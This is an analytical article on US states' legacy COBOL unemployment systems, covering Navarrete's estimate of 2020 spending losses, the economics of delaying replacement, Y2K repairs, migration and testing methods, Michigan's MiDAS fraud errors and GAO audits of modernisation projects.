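Navarrete tested this by comparing the 28 states that used COBOL for unemployment benefits in 2020 with the 22 that did not. No official list existed, so he classified the states from news articles, emails to officials and information from a national technical support centre, and filled gaps with a few other sources. He measured spending in each state as the seasonally adjusted change from its January 2020 level, using daily credit and debit card data that cover about 10% of US card purchases.

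His method is a two-way fixed-effects regression. In simplified form, it fits this equation to every state and day from February to December 2020:

```
spending = b × (COBOL state × after 13 March)
           + controls + state effect + day effect + error
```

The state effect accounts for constant differences between states, and the day effect accounts for changes common to the whole country on a given day. The number b is the extra change in spending in COBOL states after the emergency declaration of 13 March. If the two groups started level, and spending then averaged 10% below January in COBOL states and 7% below in the others, b would be minus 3 percentage points. It measures the effect of old systems only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The groups did move together in the six weeks before the declaration, and annual data for 2012 to 2019 look similar.

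Navarrete's main estimate is that spending fell 2.8 points further in COBOL states. The gap was widest 11 weeks after the declaration, at 4.4 points, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year. The average changes with the choice of controls:

| What the comparison allows for | Extra fall in COBOL states (points) |
|---|---|
| State and day effects only | 4.1 |
| Also the 2016 Republican vote share (main estimate) | 2.8 |
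| Also Covid-19 cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Also poverty, education, urban population, benefit generosity, and income from hotels and restaurants | 2.6 |
| Also the unemployment rate | 2.4 |
| A Republican governor in place of the vote share | 3.0 |
| The same, with the five state characteristics | 2.1 |
| Weighted mixes of similar non-COBOL states | 3.7 to 4.8 |

Controlling for politics reduces the spending gap the most. COBOL states leaned more Democratic, and Google location data show that their residents stayed home more during the pandemic, so they would probably have spent less in shops and restaurants even if every benefit had arrived on time. Navarrete uses the Republican vote share as a proxy for this caution and for differences in state policy, which removes about a third of the gap. Vote share is a rough measure of caution, so the remaining 2.8 points may still reflect some of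 it.

Navarrete also checked whether other federal money could explain the result. COBOL states received similar amounts per person to other states in business loans, stimulus payments and food assistance. In another test, he labelled 28 states at random as COBOL states and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. Fewer than a tenth of the trials produced a gap as large as the real one, which is moderate evidence. The results by income are mixed. Spending fell by about 3 points in the middle two quarters and showed no clear effect in the richest quarter, as one would expect of people who seldom lost their jobs. But the poorest quarter showed no clear effect either, although a late benefit should matter a great deal to them. Navarrete suggests that the data for this group are noisier, or that fewer of them gave up on claiming.

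The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states, or by up to 4.0 points more with further controls. Navarrete probably understates the uncertainty of these estimates, because he clusters the standard errors by month, although COBOL use varies by state. In each of the last six months of 2020, more than 15% of claims in both groups of states had taken over 70 days, up from under 2.5% before the pandemic. Most of the long delays would therefore have happened without COBOL.

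That makes the gap in spending look rather large. Peter Ganong and colleagues, whom Navarrete cites, estimated that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. Cards account for about half of consumption, so a 2.8-point gap in card spending comes to about 1.4% of consumption even if nothing else fell. It would be surprising if slower systems cancelled half the supplement's effect while delaying only two to four more claims in every hundred beyond 70 days. The payment data understate the harm because they leave out the time people spent trying to file and the people who gave up. Lost income also spreads when shops lose customers and cut staff. But Navarrete's evidence on people who gave up is weak. One version of his calculation implies 4.5 million of them, and the effect disappears when he accounts for how generous each state's benefits were. Other differences between the states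 probably explain part of the 2.8-point gap.

Navarrete uses COBOL as a proxy for a system that its owner has not modernised, and does not treat the language itself as the cause. He says that COBOL can do the same tasks as any modern language, and that before the pandemic COBOL states had a smaller share of very late claims than the others. An unmodernised system may also have tangled code, a website that doesn't work on a phone, and too few people who can change it. The study cannot separate these factors, so it supports the governors' complaint about old systems but does not show that COBOL was the part that failed.

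### From $181 billion to $40 billion

The study is best known for its estimate of the cost, which has shrunk from draft to draft. The current version estimates a loss of at least $40 billion in 2019 dollars, about 0.3% of the COBOL states' output. Navarrete multiplies the 2.8% fall by the yearly spending it could affect in those states, then by 121/365, because he counts only the months when claimants received the $600. His result implies that the yearly spending was about $4.3 trillion.

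The October 2021 draft, whose abstract Slashdot reproduced, gave a fall of 4.4 points and a loss of $181 billion in 2012 dollars. The fall is close to the 4.1 points that the present draft reports before it controls for politics, so that control probably explains most of the later reduction. Navarrete (2024) had already lowered the estimate to 2.8 points but still reported a loss of $105 billion, because he counted the whole period from 13 March to the end of December. Shortening the period to 121 days would alone reduce the loss to about $43 billion. The version that Slashdot covered in October 2025 included the $40 billion figure.

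The "at least" in "at least $40 billion" reflects Navarrete's cautious assumptions that nothing was lost outside those four months or outside the kinds of spending people do by card. It doesn't account for statistical error. The 95% confidence interval around his estimate runs from about 0.2 to 5.4 points, or $3 billion to $77 billion by the same arithmetic, so the direction of the effect is fairly well supported but the amount is not.

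### Wisconsin's rejected claims

Wisconsin's old benefit system slowed payments after people had filed. By 2020 it had grown to about 8.6 million lines of code through 50 years of updates and extensions. It rejected claims it could not complete automatically, and these went to a team in the state's Department of Workforce Development that specialised in adjustments and special programmes. In earlier years the system had rejected between 50,000 and 100,000 claims. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000, and the team grew from 16 people to 140, Navarrete reports.

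As claims surged in Wisconsin, the team grew almost ninefold, while the number of rejected claims rose to between two and a half and five times its earlier level. New staff are slower than experienced ones, which may account for part of the difference. Navarrete attributes it to harder claims, because the CARES Act's schemes for longer benefits and for the self-employed brought rules that took staff more time to apply. In June 2020 the department was still working on claims from March.

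The department also depended on paper. Hamilton Consulting's *Wisconsin unemployment system will get yearly checkups after overhaul* reports that claimants could send supporting documents only by mail or fax, and that staff then typed the contents into the mainframe. Still's *A perfect storm in Wisconsin jobless claims prompted tech overhaul* reports that Amy Pechacek, who took over the department in September 2020, called the crisis a "perfect storm" and listed staffing, training, eligibility rules and the federal supplements as factors alongside technology. A faster website would have helped people in Wisconsin file, but it would also have sent more claims to the same staff.

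### Florida's newer system

Florida had already left COBOL. It launched a new online system, CONNECT, in 2013, and Navarrete counts Florida among the modernised states. In spring 2020 the CONNECT website failed repeatedly because it could not handle the number of people trying to use it, and the state resorted to handing out paper application forms. This happened even though Florida's benefits were among the simplest in the country to calculate. They were also among the least generous, at no more than $275 a week for 12 weeks, compared with up to $713 for 26 weeks in New Jersey.

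Florida's experience is what the front-end diagnosis would predict, and it shows that a state could fail badly without any COBOL. It is consistent with Navarrete's result, which compares averages, but his "modern" group includes systems like CONNECT. The 2.8-point difference is therefore between old systems and the newer ones states actually had, some of which worked badly, rather than between old systems and one that could have met the demand.

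Florida's difficulties may also have been partly deliberate. Navarrete suggests that states with low benefits might be discouraging claims through extra paperwork and requirements, which they can impose as easily with new software as with old. GAO studied six states at different stages of modernisation, and in all six, claimants or their advocates reported persistent problems such as long waits on the phone, even after the states had hired more staff and added functions to their systems.

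### Where the three systems stand now

Of the three states, only Florida has replaced its COBOL system, and it did so before the pandemic. In 2021 its legislature set up a programme to modernise the replacement, CONNECT.

New Jersey has rebuilt the part of its system that claimants see. The U.S. Department of Labor chose it as one of the first two states for a national effort to improve unemployment insurance, and describes the approach as improving the system piece by piece instead of waiting years for a complete replacement. The State of New Jersey (2024) announced a new online application in May 2024 after extensive testing with users. But Route Fifty's *Inside the Department of Labor's collaboration with New Jersey* (2024) reported that the application still passes claims to the mainframe, and that the state calls replacing the mainframe a long-term project. In September 2025 the New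 Jersey Department of Labor (2025) said its modernisation, which began in May 2022, was still under way. If Hinshaw and Hicks were right about 2020, the state has repaired the part that failed, but this does not make the rules in the back end easier to change.

Wisconsin tried to replace the back end of its unemployment system. In September 2021 it hired the software firm Flexion under a four-year contract worth up to $16.5 million. A year later the team released a benefit estimator that checked its results against the old system, then began adding the more complicated rules. The contract ended in July 2024 with the mainframe still in place. The state turned to Google's public-sector division, which spent several months working out how much work remained and then began looking for a faster method, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Project Updates* (2025).

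In May 2025 the US Labor Department cancelled $29 million of Wisconsin's modernisation grants, and the state shelved its plan to rebuild its unemployment system in the cloud. It now plans to have a vendor convert the COBOL programs into a modern language on the state's own servers. By the end of March 2026 it had spent about $52 million of its remaining $81 million in federal relief funds. In *2021 Wisconsin Act 4 Quarterly Report*, Blumenfeld and Pechacek (2026) told legislators that the money would not cover full modernisation, or even the work needed to put the converted code into service.

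Navarrete took the $16.5 million contract as typical and concluded that all 28 COBOL states could modernise for less than $500 million, a small fraction of the $40 billion he thinks they lost. At $81 million each, the total would be about $2.3 billion, and Wisconsin's experience suggests that even this would not be enough. That is still far below $40 billion, but it is close to $3 billion, the bottom of his statistical range for the loss.

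Meanwhile Wisconsin is building tools around the old system. One sends claims that the mainframe cannot process to a modern module and returns the results to the mainframe. This automates part of the work that staff did by hand in 2020. Developers also have to lengthen the account numbers that the tax side of the system assigns to employers, because in 2025 the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development expected to run out of unused numbers within three to four years.

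## Why owners postpone replacement

Every year, an agency with an old system either starts to replace it or keeps it for another year. A budget that covers only maintenance postpones replacement even if nobody formally decides to wait. Waiting can look cheaper each year, even if the overall delay ends badly.

### The yearly choice

An agency that waits pays for another year of expensive maintenance and risks a crisis while the old system is still running. In return it keeps the project money for a year longer, and can earn interest on it or put off borrowing it. Replacing now is cheaper than waiting a year roughly when:

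```
(m − m′) + sD > (r − h)K,   where K = R / (1 − p)
```

The left side is the cost of waiting, where m and m′ are the yearly running costs of the old and new systems, s is the chance in any year of a shock like that of 2020, and D is the extra damage the old system would then cause. The right side is the saving from waiting, where r is the interest rate, h is the yearly growth in the cost of replacement, and K is the project's cost adjusted for the risk of failure. If each attempt costs R and fails with probability p, an agency that keeps trying until one succeeds needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so K = R/(1 − p). This overstates the cost for an agency that cancels a bad project early.

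Suppose each attempt at replacement costs $200 million and has a 30% chance of failing. The agency then needs 1.43 attempts on average, so the expected cost, K, is about $286 million. At 4% interest, with no growth in the replacement cost, waiting a year saves about $11.4 million. If the old system costs $8 million a year more to run than the new one would, the agency gains $3.4 million by waiting. As long as these figures hold, waiting another year saves the same amount, so the agency can postpone for decades without making a mistake in any single year.

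If there is also a 2% yearly chance of a shock that does $1.4 billion of damage, the expected damage is $28 million a year. The $1.4 billion is Navarrete's estimate of at least $40 billion in lost output, divided among the 28 COBOL states. Waiting then costs $36 million, more than three times what it saves. Replacing would be cheaper even if such a shock came only once in 400 years.

Other assumptions change the answer again:

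| Assumptions | Waiting costs | Waiting saves | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | $8.0m | $11.4m | Wait |
| 2% chance of $1.4bn damage | $36.0m | $11.4m | Replace |
| 2% chance of $107m damage | $10.1m | $11.4m | Wait |
| No shock, replacement cost rises 2% a year | $8.0m | $5.7m | Replace |
| 2% chance of $1.4bn damage, replacement cost falls 10% a year | $36.0m | $40.0m | Wait |

At the bottom of Navarrete's statistical range, each state's share of the loss is $107 million, so his study alone isn't enough to determine whether the risk justifies replacement. The decision depends as much on how fast replacement costs grow. An agency that expects better tools to make replacement much cheaper can reasonably wait, even if it counts everyone's losses and not just its own.

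The $200 million is plausible for a large state, since New York's new unemployment system cost about $188 million, according to Campbell and Chen (2026), in *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade*. The 2% is harder to check. There have been between one and five pandemics a century, and three on average, according to *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes*. Few of them closed businesses as the one in 2020 did, but a deep recession can also overload a benefit system. The failure rate and the $8 million are only illustrations.

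The formula also leaves out the time a project takes. New York's was under way by 2017, and the state switched over in November 2026, with the pandemic arriving in between. An agency that starts a year earlier gets the benefits a year earlier, but only once the project is finished. Discounted at 4% a year for nine years, the $36 million is worth about $25 million today, which is still more than the agency saves by waiting.

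### Damage that other people pay for

Very little of the $1.4 billion would appear in the agency's accounts. In 2020 the loss fell on claimants who went without income and on shops that lost customers. The federal government paid for the pandemic benefits, including those paid out through fraud and error. GAO told Congress that estimated improper payments in unemployment insurance rose from $8.0 billion in fiscal 2020 to $78.1 billion in fiscal 2021. Most of that increase came from the fivefold growth in total payments, but the share paid improperly also doubled, to about 19%. The Labor Department's inspector general named old systems as one reason states failed to detect such payments.

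An agency that considers only its own budget leaves sD out of the calculation, so it waits. In the example, replacement would become the cheaper choice only if the agency bore at least about an eighth of the damage itself. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The usual remedy is for someone who answers to those outsiders to pay for the replacement or order it, which for a benefit system means the state legislature or Congress. A bank has a stronger reason of its own to act, because customers who can't get to their money may leave.

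### Yearly budgets and short careers

Maintaining an old system fits into a yearly budget, but replacing it takes several adequate budgets in a row. States told GAO that declining or inconsistent funding for unemployment insurance administration made modernisation projects hard to plan. A federal tax on employers pays for administering ordinary unemployment insurance, and Congress decides how much of the money states get. A witness named Dixon told the House Budget Committee that this funding was $2.21 billion in 2001 and $2.14 billion in 2020. That is a fall of about a third after inflation. GAO found a similar fall of 32% between 2010 and 2019, though some decline was to be expected because unemployment was very high in 2010.

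A short planning horizon can rule out a replacement even when money is available. *On the Economics of the Software Replacement Problem* (Gode, Barua and Mukhopadhyay, 1990) describes yearly maintenance costs that rise as changes accumulate and fall again after a rewrite. Suppose maintenance costs a total of T² million dollars over the first T years after a system is new, and a rewrite costs $30 million. Over ten years, maintaining the old system costs $100 million, while rewriting it at the halfway point brings the total to $80 million, with $25 million of maintenance in each half. Over six years, the totals are $36 million without a rewrite and $48 million with one at the halfway point. In this example, a rewrite saves money only if the owner plans at least eight years ahead.

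Gode and colleagues assume a limited planning period partly because managers expect to be involved for a limited time. They also proved that if a rewrite gets more expensive as the system grows, the best time for a single rewrite, if there is one, comes before the middle of that period. Owners who wait until maintenance becomes unbearable therefore usually rewrite too late.

A later model gives owners a better reason to wait. In *Timing of Software Replacement*, Chan, Chung and Ho (1994) pointed out that a rewrite makes each change easier but does not reduce the number of changes users request. If requests are growing quickly, most will come late in the period, and a later rewrite means that more of them arrive while the new system is still in good order. Rapid change can therefore be a reason to delay. But the model also includes the time a rewrite takes, which is a reason to start earlier,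 because programmers must meanwhile maintain the old system and build any new requests into the replacement as well. Neither model includes the risk that the project fails or that a crisis hits the old system.

Officials also have to think about blame. With the illustrative figures, an official who starts a replacement has a 30% chance of a failed project, while one who waits through a four-year term has about an 8% chance of a shock and can point out that the system was decades old when they arrived, as several governors did in 2020. Legislators also remember failures. When Vermont extended the pause in an $80 million overhaul of its computer systems in November 2026, one lawmaker complained that "we're doing this over and over again" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Vermont’s $80M IT overhaul pause lengthens as ‘shocking’ audit finds more concerns*).

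Even a replacement project that goes well causes harm on a known date. New York planned to shut its unemployment system for nine to twelve days to move more than 5 billion records, and about 106,000 people were claiming each week at the time. Campbell and Chen spoke to a claimant who needed the money for her mortgage. The New York State Department of Labor announced the launch in mid-November (*New York launches upgraded unemployment insurance system*, 2026). Everyone could see who was responsible for the interruption, but nobody can identify the claimants another postponement would have hurt.

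### Connected systems and a dominant supplier

A benefit system exchanges files with employers, banks, the tax department and federal agencies. Many of these files have fixed layouts like Maria Lopez's record, so if the new system changes a layout, every recipient has to change its programs, on its own schedule and at its own expense. The agency can avoid this by translating the new records back into the old layout, but then the new system keeps old limits, such as four digits for a weekly wage. The old and new systems may also have to run side by side for a time, which states gave as a reason for their trouble with modernisation in a 2013 GAO report that Navarrete cites.

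Because IBM makes most mainframes, an agency that wants to keep its programs unchanged has few other suppliers to choose from. The agency in the example saves $3.4 million a year by staying, so a supplier that knew this could raise its yearly charges by almost that much without giving the agency a reason to leave. That figure is an upper limit on such an increase and doesn't show what IBM actually charges. IBM has also kept each generation of mainframes compatible with the last, which spared customers forced rewrites but removed an occasion to decide whether to replace the software.

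Owners that leave IBM still depend on suppliers. States told GAO that they had too few vendors for modernisation projects, and that they lacked the staff to maintain a new system after the vendor left.

### Path dependence and its critics

Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on earlier events, including accidental ones, as well as on present costs and benefits. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which gave three reasons why the standard typewriter keyboard survived: typists' skills and the machines had to match, each new user made the layout more attractive to the next, and people could not get back what they had invested in training. A benefit system has counterparts to all three. Its files are connected, it relies on a shared stock of COBOL programmers and tools, and its millions of lines of code would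 be worthless elsewhere.

W. Brian Arthur put the argument in mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his example, one technology is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. A rival starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten, so it would be better for everyone once more than thirty people used it. But the first user chooses the technology worth 10, which makes it even more attractive to the second user, and nobody ever tries the rival. Arthur also showed that when users have different tastes and arrive in random order, chance can decide which technology wins.

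*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed David's main example, the QWERTY keyboard. David had relied on US Navy tests in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard soon recovered the cost of retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis found these tests poorly controlled and suspected that August Dvorak, who had patented the keyboard, had been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining. In later work, they argued that an outcome is inefficient only if people knew of a better one and could have switched to it for less than the switch was worth. By that test, owning something you wouldn't choose if you were starting again does not prove a mistake.

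Under the replacement formula, the agency in the example is right to keep its system if it counts only its own costs and gains, because replacement would cost it more than it would gain. But if the $1.4 billion estimate is anywhere near correct, the state as a whole would gain from replacing the system. Replacement is also feasible, since 22 states had left COBOL by 2020. History explains why replacement is expensive, but the agency fails to do it even when the public would benefit because the agency pays for the project while others bear the losses from delay.

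Arthur's version also fits COBOL less well than it once did. Most new software uses other languages, so the advantages of a large community of users now favour COBOL's rivals. Owners stay mostly because of the code they wrote themselves. If those advantages had been their main reason for staying, they would have switched to other languages too.

### Federal money arrives and disappears

In 2021, after the failures of 2020, Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to improve access to unemployment systems, payment times and defences against fraud. According to the department's *Insights and Successes*, this was the first time it had received major resources to improve these systems together with the states.

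Congress took back half of it, $1 billion, in the June 2023 law that raised the debt ceiling, which cut 87 accounts according to the House Budget Committee's *Largest Rescissions Package in History*. About $500 million was left to distribute, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Route Fifty's *Unemployment insurance modernization takes hit in Congress* (2023) reported that on 13 July the department cancelled funding competitions it had announced, including one for modernising technology. The same day, the department published a smaller plan, with $200 million for technology projects, $100 million for fraud prevention and recovery, and $77 million to carry out its expert teams' recommendations.

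The Department of Labor had awarded more than $780 million in grants by May 2025, when it ended every grant still active. States had expected to have until the end of 2028 to spend the money. The Washington Examiner's *Labor Department cuts $400 million from unemployment benefits system ‘riddled with waste’* (2025) put the cancelled sum at roughly $400 million. A state that had already paid a supplier was to end the contract and ask for a partial refund, according to the department's *ARPA Grant Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

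Labor argued that the previous administration had wasted the money on "bureaucratic" equity projects. Andy Stettner, who had run the modernisation office under that administration, replied that the grants paid for the anti-fraud work the new administration said it wanted, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). More than 225 projects were complete by then. Three months later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access* (2025) gave the critics some support. It examined $219 million in grants for equitable access and found that the department had not ensured they showed results. The audit covered only one group of grants, however, and missing evidence of improvement is weaker than evidence of waste. In 2026, Labor accused Pennsylvania and other states of "egregious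 systemic issues", and Pennsylvania answered that Labor had cancelled grants it was using partly to fight fraud, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

Even the original $2 billion would not have been enough to replace the old systems. In July 2022, 32 of the 53 states and territories still used one for benefits, taxes or both. Split evenly among those 32, the money comes to about $63 million each, less than the $81 million that proved too little in Wisconsin, and Congress meant it to pay for other things as well. Providing the money after a crisis and then cutting it may have done more harm than the size of the sum. States have a reason to delay replacement if they expect Congress to pay after the next crisis, and those that lost a grant halfway through a project have a reason not to start another.

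### The Year 2000 repairs

Owners behaved very differently in the late 1990s. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 00 and place it before 1999. Unemployment offices faced the problem early because a claim opened in January 1999 stayed valid for a year, and a program that compared 00 with 99 could treat the claim as expired before it began. Government Executive's *Y2K deadline comes early at Labor Department* (1998) reported that the deadline was therefore 4 January 1999, and that unemployment insurance would be the first federal programme to handle dates in 2000 in live operation.

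The Year 2000 repair was simple, but programmers had to make it everywhere. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, quoted an analyst who attributed the difficulty entirely to the size and scope of the work. Owners first had to find out what systems they had. In a GAO survey, states counted 421 systems for seven federal welfare programmes alone and expected to spend about $545 million on repairs. The Labor Department gave each state at least $1 million for unemployment systems and had paid out $245 million by August 1999, according to GAO's *Reported Y2K Readiness of State Employment Security Agencies' Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (1999).

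The department also required states to have their repairs independently checked and hired a contractor to grade the reports. By September 1999 the contractor had given 20 of the 53 benefit systems a low probability of being ready and only 7 a high probability. Another 11 states had sent no report. GAO's staff then visited six agencies. Kentucky and Utah had declared their benefit systems ready, but the parts that took claims by telephone were not. California was still waiting for scanners. Poor documentation had delayed New Mexico and worried the inspectors in Kentucky and Utah.

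Three states took a shortcut by writing a fixed end date for the benefit year into applicants' files, and would have to correct the data later, according to Route Fifty's *Unemployment payments are safe, Labor says* (1999). The Virgin Islands planned for staff to write cheques by hand if necessary. Four systems failed in January 1999, possibly because of the date problem, but emergency measures kept the payments going. The turn of the century brought only minor disruptions. The early failures and the faulty parts that GAO found show that at least some of the danger was real, although some people concluded that it had been exaggerated.

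The year 2000 deadline turned a small yearly chance of damage into a near certainty on a known date, when the people in charge would still be in their jobs. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lessons learned* (2000), Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said that managers acted once they understood that programmes would stop and that they would be held responsible. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) gave much of the credit to steady oversight by Congress and regular progress reports.

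The job was also much cheaper than replacement. The Labor Department's $245 million averaged less than $5 million per system. Even after allowing for prices roughly doubling since then, that is a small fraction of what New York spent. The states fixed how their old programs handled dates and kept using them. More than half of the states were still running COBOL twenty years later.

### Prudence or neglect

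Owners had good reasons to leave a working system alone. COBOL systems had coped with claims in normal times, so an official in 2019 would have seen little to gain from a risky replacement. Florida had taken that risk, and its new system failed. A state's generosity with benefits doesn't explain whether it waited. Navarrete notes that generous states, such as New Jersey and California, were no more likely to have modernised, while the less generous Florida and North Carolina had done so.

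Owners' failure to test their old systems adequately while they postponed replacement is harder to defend. In a GAO survey published in 2016, 29 of 48 states said their systems had significant limitations. Yet the national association of state workforce agencies later said that states had not tested their systems enough with large volumes of claims. Such a test costs little compared with a new system, and might have shown before 2020 that the websites could be overloaded. According to MeriTalk, GAO found in 2023 that the Labor Department had still not finalised performance standards for state systems, which limited its ability to tell whether they worked well.

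This neglect also undermines the case for waiting, because a replacement project is more likely to fail after experts leave and nobody updates the manual. If a year's delay raises the chance of failure in the example from 30% to 31%, the expected cost of replacement grows by $4.1 million. Waiting then saves the agency only $7.3 million and costs it $8 million, so it should replace the system now, even counting only its own budget. An agency can justify postponement on cost only if it spends enough in the meantime to maintain its understanding of the old system.

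## How old systems are replaced and why projects fail

The owner of an old system can wrap it, move it to other hardware, translate its code, replace it piece by piece, or rewrite it all at once. Each method changes more than the one before and usually requires more knowledge of the old system. The fictional benefit program is a useful test of these methods because it contains one rule that is easy to miss (a field with no decimal places, which rounds payments down to whole dollars) and one that nobody can explain (the exception for employer 4471).

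### From wrapping to rewriting

Wrapping leaves the old programs in place and adds new software around them. New Jersey did this in 2024 with an online application that passes claims to the mainframe. The developers need to know what the mainframe accepts and returns, down to the position of each character in a record, but not how it calculates a benefit. Claimants get a better website, but the agency learns nothing new about the hidden rounding or the cannery exception, and the next change in the law will be just as hard to program.

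An owner can also move its programs unchanged to other hardware, which the industry calls rehosting. Moving to a newer IBM mainframe is fairly easy because IBM keeps its machines compatible. Moving to ordinary servers may save more money, but the programs then run with a different operating system, database and compiler, so the owner has to know everything outside the code that the programs depend on. For example, IBM mainframes normally sort letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits first, so an overnight run could process claims in a different order after the move. A claimant might then receive a new payment before the agency has recovered an old overpayment. Rehosting also doesn't make the business rules in the code any easier to understand.

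Translation turns the COBOL into a newer language such as Java. The translator must know exactly how each COBOL statement behaves, including what it does silently. For example, copying a number into WORK-AMOUNT drops the cents, and a translation that kept them would break the savings law. AI models can now do much of this work, though *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) describes preserving business logic and arithmetic precision as the real test. Even a perfect translation would carry the exception for employer 4471 into Java without explaining it. The agency could hire from a larger pool of programmers, but its remaining COBOL experts would have to learn unfamiliar code.

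In piecemeal replacement, new software takes over one function at a time while the old system does the rest. The owner has to know where one function ends and another begins. If an agency starts with appeals, for example, the new software needs payment records from the mainframe, and a successful appeal has to change a payment there, so developers must build temporary links in both directions. A failure in the new software affects appeals and perhaps little else, and the team learns the old system's rules gradually. But the team knows nothing yet about the parts it hasn't reached, and if the money runs out halfway, the agency has two systems to maintain.

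A complete rewrite ends with a switch to the new system on a set date. The team needs a full list of the rules to finish, and the only full list is the old code. If the team worked from the agency's outdated manual, the new system would include the allowance for children but leave out the cannery settlement and the savings law. The agency would understand the new system well at launch, because people had just written down what it should do, but it would not know which old rules were missing until a claimant complained.

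Real projects mix these methods. Wisconsin, for example, has turned from rewriting to translation, with some wrapping in the meantime.

### How to show that two systems match

Testing usually begins with real past claims and the results the old system gave for them. The team runs the claims through the new system and checks that every payment matches the old one to the cent. It can repeat this with little effort after each change to the software.

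Tests that use recorded cases can miss rare rules. If a rule affects one claim in 50,000, a random sample of 100,000 claims has about a 14% chance of containing none of them. The team therefore needs to read the old code and choose at least one case for every branch, including employer 4471. If a random sample of *n* cases produces no mismatch, the team can be 95% confident only that the true mismatch rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100,000 cases that is 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to about 150 wrong payments a year at an agency that makes 5 million.

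In parallel running, the agency processes each day's new claims on both systems, pays people from the old one, and compares the results. This can reveal faults that depend on timing, volume or the order of the overnight programs. It has to last long enough to include jobs that run only at the end of a quarter or year. It is expensive because the agency pays for two systems and for staff to investigate every difference. It works only while both systems can take the same inputs, which becomes difficult if the new website asks claimants different questions.

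Reconciliation checks that the data arrived intact. After copying the records, the team compares the number of claims and the total money owed in the old and new systems. The totals can match even when individual balances are wrong, for instance if one claimant's balance is $50 too high and another's is $50 too low, so the team also has to compare individual accounts.

A small difference in rounding shows why these checks need to be exact. Suppose a bank account holds $1,234.56 and earns 4.375% interest a year. The interest for one day is:

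```
1,234.56 × 0.04375 / 365 = $0.14798
```

If the result goes into a field with two decimal places, COBOL drops the remaining digits and stores $0.14, unless the programmer has written ROUNDED. A replacement in another language may round to $0.15, and no customer is likely to notice the extra cent. Across five million accounts with this balance, though, the difference is $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. With varied balances, only about half the accounts would round up, so the difference would be nearer $25,000 a day.

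A matching result can also be misleading. If a program divides by 360 days, as some financial contracts specify, it calculates interest of $0.15003, and if it then drops the extra digits, it also stores $0.15. The team can distinguish the two methods only by testing other balances. At $1,300, for example, rounding with a 365-day year gives $0.16, and dropping digits with a 360-day year gives $0.15.

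Someone still has to decide which amount is right. The account contract may specify $0.15, in which case the old system has been underpaying customers for years. A comparison with the old system counts its mistakes as correct, so fixing one in the new system produces thousands of harmless mismatches that can hide a real fault. It is usually safer to reproduce the mistake, finish the comparison, and then fix the mistake separately.

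### Michigan's false fraud findings

Comparing a new system with the old one does little to test rules that the old one did not have. In October 2013 Michigan replaced a mainframe unemployment system about 30 years old with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which cost about $47 million. MiDAS paid benefits and also determined, often without human review, whether claimants had committed fraud.

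Among other methods, MiDAS compared the wages that claimants reported each week with those that employers reported each quarter. When the two disagreed, it could spread the quarterly wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and truthfully report no wages for the other seven. Spreading the $6,000 over the quarter gives about $462 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden that amount in every week of unemployment. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

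The agency later reviewed the fraud findings made from October 2013 to August 2015. The software had made 40,195 findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

Running both systems in parallel would have shown that MiDAS found far more fraud than the old one, but officials could have taken the increase as a success because Michigan wanted to find more fraud. It would have been better to have staff check a sample of the findings by hand. Because 85% of the findings were wrong, a sample of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Staff involvement alone did not prevent errors, since 44% of findings were wrong even in cases where staff had taken part.

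### The states' record

In July 2023 GAO published an audit of unemployment projects in eight states. It chose them for variety, so they are not a representative sample. Two had finished by February 2023, and the dates and costs for the other six are plans:

| State | Status in February 2023 | Project dates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Finished | 2012–2018 | $90m |
| Pennsylvania | Finished (benefits and appeals only) | 2015–2021 | $32m |
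| Texas | Under way | 2018–2024 | $76m |
| Arkansas | Under way | 2023–2025 | $35m |
| Nevada | Under way | 2021–2025 | $72m |
| Tennessee | Under way | 2021–2025 | Not settled |
| Delaware | Under way | 2022–2026 | $49m–$85m |
| Ohio | Tax system finished, benefits in planning | 2018–not settled | $36m for tax |

Both finished projects took about six years, while the plans for the others allowed as little as two. By those plans, every state except Ohio should have finished by the end of 2026, but Wisconsin's abandoned rebuild shows that a planned date is weak evidence that a project will finish.

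The audit also showed that states may need to modernise again after leaving COBOL. Nevada finished a new system in 2015 and Tennessee replaced its benefit and appeals systems in 2016, and both were modernising again about seven years later.

States reported gains, such as more stable systems after a move to cloud computing and less paperwork. Their most common difficulty was staffing. Most of the eight had too few people for the project and lacked the expertise it required. An agency's experts on the old system have to explain it to the new team while also keeping it running, so a project adds work for the people who are already scarcest. Federal advice did not always allow for this. For *Modernizing Unemployment Insurance*, Antonioli, Gitis and Malde (2024) interviewed officials from 11 states that had worked with the Labor Department's expert teams. The officials mostly valued the help,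 but some thought the recommended timelines and funding were unrealistic.

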